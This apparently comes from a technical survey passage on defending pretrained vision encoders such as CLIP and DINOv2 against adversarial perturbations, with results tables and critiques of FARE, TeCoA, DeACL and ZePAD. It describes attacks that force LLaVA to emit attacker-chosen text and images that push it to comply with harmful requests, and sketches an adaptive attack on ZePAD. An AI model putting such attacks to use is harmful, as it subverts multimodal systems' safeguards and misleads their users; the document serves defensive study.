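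Long training times are one reason why so much of this evidence comes from small images. ImageNet has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. Even if each image took no longer to process, ACL's 32.7 hours would become about 35 days on the same card, and ImageNet images are much larger. The RoCL, ACL, DYNACL and ProFeAT experiments all used images of 96 × 96 pixels or smaller, and Jiang and colleagues left larger models and datasets to future work. The tie with supervised training has therefore been shown only on small images. It may not hold at ImageNet scale, since a gap opened for DYNACL++ on a larger network.

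## Making large pretrained encoders robust

A research group can retrain a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for every new defence, but it cannot easily retrain CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained for 32 epochs on 400 million image-caption pairs. Adversarial training with ten attack steps per image would take about 11 times as much compute as the original training. Defences for large encoders therefore usually start from the pretrained weights and continue training briefly.

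An attack on one model that uses a public encoder can also work on others that share it. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two vision-language models that have different language models but the same CLIP image encoder. The encoder passes an image's features to the language model, which describes the image or answers questions about it. Images perturbed to attack OpenFlamingo, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, lowered LLaVA's captioning score from 115.5 to 25.5.

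### Attacking the encoder without knowing the task

In a downstream-agnostic attack, the attacker has the encoder's weights but not the head, the labels or the task, and looks for a perturbation within the budget that moves the features as far as possible. Researchers use the same search to measure an encoder's robustness without labels. In a universal version of the attack, the attacker looks for a single perturbation that works on many images.

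*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) contrasts this with task-specific attacks, which also use the head. In an example with DINOv2, a larger successor to DINO, only the task-agnostic perturbation fooled both a classifier and a segmentation model. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets the encoder's attention instead of its output features. Attention determines how strongly each part of an image influences the others, and the attack shifts it towards irrelevant parts.

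An attacker who knows both the encoder and the head should do at least as much damage as one who knows only the encoder, because an attack on the features alone may move them a long way in a direction that the head ignores. But knowing the encoder is often enough for a successful attack. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, attacked the features of DINO and DINOv2 with 20 PGD steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The accuracy of a small DINOv2 with a linear head fell from 94% to 1% on CIFAR-10.

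The attack by Kowalczuk and colleagues does depend on the type of task. These encoders are vision transformers, which output one feature vector for the whole image and one for each patch. They attacked the whole-image vector for classification and the patch vectors for tasks that label every pixel. An attacker who knew nothing about the task would have to guess which to attack, or attack both.

### Fine-tuning with text and without it

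CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, trained contrastively to give matching images and captions similar features. It is not self-supervised in the strict sense, because the captions describe what the images show. Training on captions also allows zero-shot classification, in which CLIP classifies images without a trained head. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose text features have the highest cosine similarity to the image's features.

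TeCoA, proposed by Mao and colleagues in 2023, makes this classifier robust through supervised adversarial training on ImageNet. For an attacked image z with true class y, its loss is

−log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

where t_k is the prompt for class k and the sum runs over all classes. Training changes only the image encoder. Because the text features of the labels guide it, this is text-guided adversarial fine-tuning.

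Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this loss. First, it involves only the ImageNet classes, so training can distort the features of images from other classes. Second, cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector. If fine-tuning changes an image's features from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the cosine similarities and the loss stay the same. But LLaVA uses the features without rescaling them, so its language model would receive numbers twice as large as those it was trained on.

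Their own method, FARE, is unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and trains φ to lower

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x) ‖²

The attack perturbs an image to increase the distance between the new encoder's features for it and the original encoder's features for the clean image, and training reduces that distance. The target is the original feature vector, so the loss needs neither labels nor text. DeACL matches features in a similar way but uses cosine similarity, which doesn't constrain their length.

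The same term also protects performance on clean images. Since δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, a low loss means the new encoder's clean features are close to the original ones. Existing heads and language models can then keep working without retraining.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove how this protects zero-shot classification. If the original features have length ‖φ₀(x)‖ and the new ones differ from them by a vector of length d, the cosine similarity to any text changes by at most

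2d / ‖φ₀(x)‖

For example, if the feature vector has a length of 10 and the difference d is 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. If the correct class leads every other class by more than 0.2, the prediction stays the same. The inequality holds for any two feature vectors, so it also covers attacked images if d is the largest difference any allowed perturbation can cause.

FARE runs for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps per update, at about 0.2% of the cost of training CLIP.

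### What the two kinds of fine-tuning achieve

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder with both methods, at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They tested zero-shot classification against the first two attacks of AutoAttack, using a targeted version of the second. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Encoder and fine-tuning budget | ImageNet clean | ImageNet at 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 other datasets at 4/255 |
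|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |

Labels help a lot on ImageNet, where TeCoA's accuracy under attack is 11 points higher than FARE's when both methods use the larger budget. On the other datasets, FARE's clean accuracy is about seven points higher, which is consistent with TeCoA distorting the features of unfamiliar classes.

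FARE's half-point lead in robust accuracy on those datasets is not meaningful, because it comes from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which even the original CLIP scores only 52.0%, close to chance. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. FARE's advantage outside ImageNet is therefore better clean accuracy at the same robustness.

The results are similar when the new encoders replace the original one inside LLaVA. The caption scores below measure agreement with human-written captions, and the answer scores are accuracies in percent. Both encoders were fine-tuned with a budget of 4/255.

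| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions (COCO), clean | Captions at 4/255 | Answers (VQAv2), clean | Answers at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE lowers LLaVA's accuracy on clean questions by about six points. It also makes LLaVA worse at judging whether an object is in a picture. LLaVA's score on a test of this ability falls from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and to 72.2 with TeCoA.

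Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as advice to sell one's stocks. They used six target outputs, with 25 images for each and 10,000 attack steps. The attack always succeeded with the original CLIP, even at 2/255, and never succeeded with the encoders fine-tuned at 4/255. These 150 attempts with one method don't justify their conclusion that such attacks are no longer possible. They also report that the attack is much less successful with only 500 steps, so the result depends on how long the attack runs. Forcing an exact sentence is also much harder than causing a wrong answer, and with FARE, attacks at 4/255 still lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions from 68.3% to 30.5%.

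The robust encoders also helped against images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. At an attack strength of 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests when using the original encoder and 15 when using FARE. With FARE and an unattacked image, it complied with 13. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

Text guidance may still be useful if the text describes more than a fixed list of classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) agrees that TeCoA overfits and that FARE avoids this by leaving out the text encoder, but proposes a method that puts text back into training.

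### From classification to segmentation and depth

An encoder meant for many tasks has to be robust on more than classification. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested robustness using linear heads for classification, segmentation, and depth estimation, which predicts how far each pixel is from the camera. They also considered SimCLR, but its features were not good enough for segmentation or depth estimation.

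They attacked each task in two ways at 8/255. One attack used only the features, and the other used the finished model and a loss suited to the task. Without a defence, DINO and both sizes of DINOv2 had 0% classification accuracy under the task-specific attack. In segmentation, their mean intersection over union was at most 6% under either attack. This score divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area and averages the result over classes.

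They then fine-tuned DINO's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with DeACL for 100 epochs. The table shows results before and after this defence. Classification and segmentation scores are percentages. Depth figures are errors, so lower is better.

| Task and dataset | Clean | Feature attack | Task-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 | 76 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 3 |
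| Classification, STL-10 | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Segmentation, Pascal VOC | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Depth, NYU-Depth v2 | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

Robustness varies more with the attack than with the task. Robustness to the feature attack transfers from classification to the other tasks, though not completely. Robustness to task-specific attacks doesn't transfer, but there was little to transfer, since under these attacks the defended classifier had at most 3% accuracy on two of the three classification datasets.

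The linear-head condition helps explain this difference. It guarantees a prediction if no allowed perturbation can move the features as far as the decision boundary. The task-specific attack changed most predictions, so the features could still move that far. The feature attack may have missed the largest movements, or it may have found large movements in directions that don't change the prediction.

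Kowalczuk and colleagues attribute DeACL's failure to the change of dataset. Its designers had pretrained, fine-tuned and tested it on CIFAR-10, while this encoder was trained only on ImageNet before the tests. The results on STL-10 fit this explanation, because its images come from ImageNet and it is the only dataset where the defence helped noticeably against the task-specific attack.

The perturbation budget is another likely cause, because the DeACL encoder was fine-tuned at 4/255 but attacked at 8/255. FARE's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that such a mismatch matters. Its CLIP encoder fine-tuned at 2/255 had 60.3% accuracy at that budget but only 25.9% at 4/255. The 60.3% also suggests that the change of dataset doesn't fully explain the failure, since FARE too used only ImageNet images for fine-tuning. This comparison is only suggestive because the encoders and classifiers differ. Attacking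 the DeACL encoder at 4/255 would show how much of the failure comes from the budget.

Training longer seems unlikely to help. Most of the improvement against the feature attack came in the first ten or so epochs, and robustness to task-specific attacks hardly changed, except on STL-10. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest training against several kinds of attack, possibly including one for each intended task. That would lose part of the benefit of a shared encoder, because its maintainers would have to know the tasks in advance.

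### A defence that combines three encoders

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, aim for robustness without any loss of clean accuracy. Their method, ZePAD, combines three encoders:

- Two are public encoders trained with different self-supervised methods. The defender fine-tunes both on labelled adversarial examples, with an extra loss that keeps the distances between attacked images' features similar to those between clean ones.
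- The third is a private encoder, which the defender trains on local clean images with SimCLR.

Each encoder has its own classification head. ZePAD adds up their predicted probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident encoders. If an encoder's highest class probability is m, its confidence is

c = m · exp( 3(m − 0.5) )

and its weight is c divided by the sum of all three confidences. The idea is that the private encoder will be most confident on clean images and the two fine-tuned ones on attacked images.

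Lei and colleagues tested ResNet-18 encoders from 11 training methods. Their main attack, AdvEncoder, needs neither the pretraining data nor the downstream task. The table gives average accuracy in percent for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. The attack budget is 10/255, and each row uses the same dataset for fine-tuning and testing.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | ZePAD, clean | Undefended, attacked | ZePAD, attacked |
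|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34 | 93.57 | 22.41 | 78.27 |
| STL-10 | 82.63 | 82.51 | 52.03 | 73.13 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.18 | 94.51 | 17.22 | 74.93 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.41 | 94.59 | 13.11 | 86.97 |

Clean accuracy rose most on traffic signs and house numbers, which look least like CIFAR-10. ZePAD trains encoders on these images, so much of the gain may come from that extra training rather than from anything specific to the defence. On CIFAR-10, where the undefended encoders were already a good fit, clean accuracy fell for some encoders, at most from 96.22% to 92.39%. "Zero sacrifice" therefore describes the average result but not every individual one.

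After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 alone, ZePAD still had 73.19% accuracy under attack on STL-10 but only 55.00% on traffic signs, so how much a single round of fine-tuning helps depends on the new task. At test time, its three encoders take about 30% longer to run than a single encoder and use more than twice the memory.

The threat model matters more than these averages. In the main tests, the attacker knows one of the two public encoders. In the tests that Lei and colleagues call "white-box", the attacker knows both of them but still doesn't know the private encoder or the heads. ZePAD kept 80.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this setting. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, assume an attacker who can compute gradients through the entire network.

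An ablation suggests that ZePAD relies heavily on the attacker's limited knowledge. For one encoder tested on animal photographs, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without a defence and 74.71% with ZePAD. Combining three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy to 59.40%, achieving about 60% of the total gain. Ordinary encoders have almost no robustness to attacks that target them directly, so this part of the gain probably arises because the attack targets a different network.

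An adaptive attack is designed around a particular defence. Here it would maximise the loss of the combined prediction, using gradients through all three encoders, their heads and the weighting. Lei and colleagues report no such attack, but the weighting formula suggests that one would work. Suppose an attacker makes the private encoder 99% confident in a wrong class, while the other two each give the correct class 60%. The private encoder then gets 73% of the total weight, so the wrong class scores at least 0.72 and the correct class about 0.16, even though two of the three encoders were right.

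This attack requires access to the private encoder, which ZePAD's threat model rules out. An attacker without that access could still train a substitute on similar data, or use a query attack such as Square Attack, which needs no weights. The published results are evidence that ZePAD resists attackers who have only the public encoders, but they don't establish the kind of robustness that AutoAttack measures.

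### DINOv2, DINOv3 and newer vision-language models

Unlike CLIP, DINOv2 learns from images alone. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that the smallest DINOv2 model is robust to blur, JPEG compression and greyscale conversion, but that an ordinary PGD attack ruins its performance on every measure. This fits the distinction between realistic changes and off-manifold noise, since robustness to realistic changes gave no protection against the noise.

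The tests of *DINOv3* (2025), DINOv2's successor, don't establish whether it resists norm-bounded attacks. They measure accuracy under common corruptions and on unusual images, and DINOv3 does best on corruptions. One test set has "Adversarial" in its name, but its photographs were chosen for their difficulty, not perturbed to fool the encoder.

Larger encoders are not necessarily more robust. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested three sizes of DINOv2, from 22 million to 304 million weights, on finding defects in product images. The smallest worked best, and its lead grew under a PGD attack at 8/255. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes to the input. The result may not apply to other tasks, because the smallest model was already the best at this one without an attack.

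FARE needs no text encoder, so it can be applied directly to DINOv2. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied it to both DINO and DINOv2, then used the fine-tuned encoders to determine which of two images looks more like a third. Fine-tuning brought the results closer to human judgements, even on clean images. Adversarial training rarely improves clean performance. It may do so here because it makes encoders less sensitive to faint patterns that people also ignore.

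Other defences leave the encoder's weights unchanged. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds learned vectors to the transformer's input. An attack on the features reduced a small DINOv2 without these vectors to 0.0% in classification and 2.8% in segmentation. Adding the vectors greatly improved performance under attack, but the attacks didn't account for them because the paper assumes the defender keeps them secret. These results, like ZePAD's, don't cover an attacker who knows the defence.

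Another option is to clean the image before it reaches the encoder. *Beyond Classification* tested a diffusion model that adds noise to an image and then removes it. Strong noise hurt every task at every encoder size, and in one example the cleaning removed a boat from the picture, leaving nothing to segment. *Dithering Defense* (2026) instead reduced the number of colour levels and spread the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, testing this on DINOv2 and on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with a frozen SigLIP image encoder.

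*Dithering Defense* justifies this approach by arguing that adversarial training of SigLIP would require retraining all of PaliGemma. That may not be necessary, because FARE replaced the frozen encoder in the LLaVA and OpenFlamingo experiments without retraining anything else. The same replacement would need to be tested in PaliGemma, but the new encoder would only have to produce features close to those of the old one.

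Comparisons between vision-language models also depend on how robustness is measured. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama's accuracy fell less, especially with larger perturbations, but it started lower, so Llama did not necessarily answer more questions correctly under attack.
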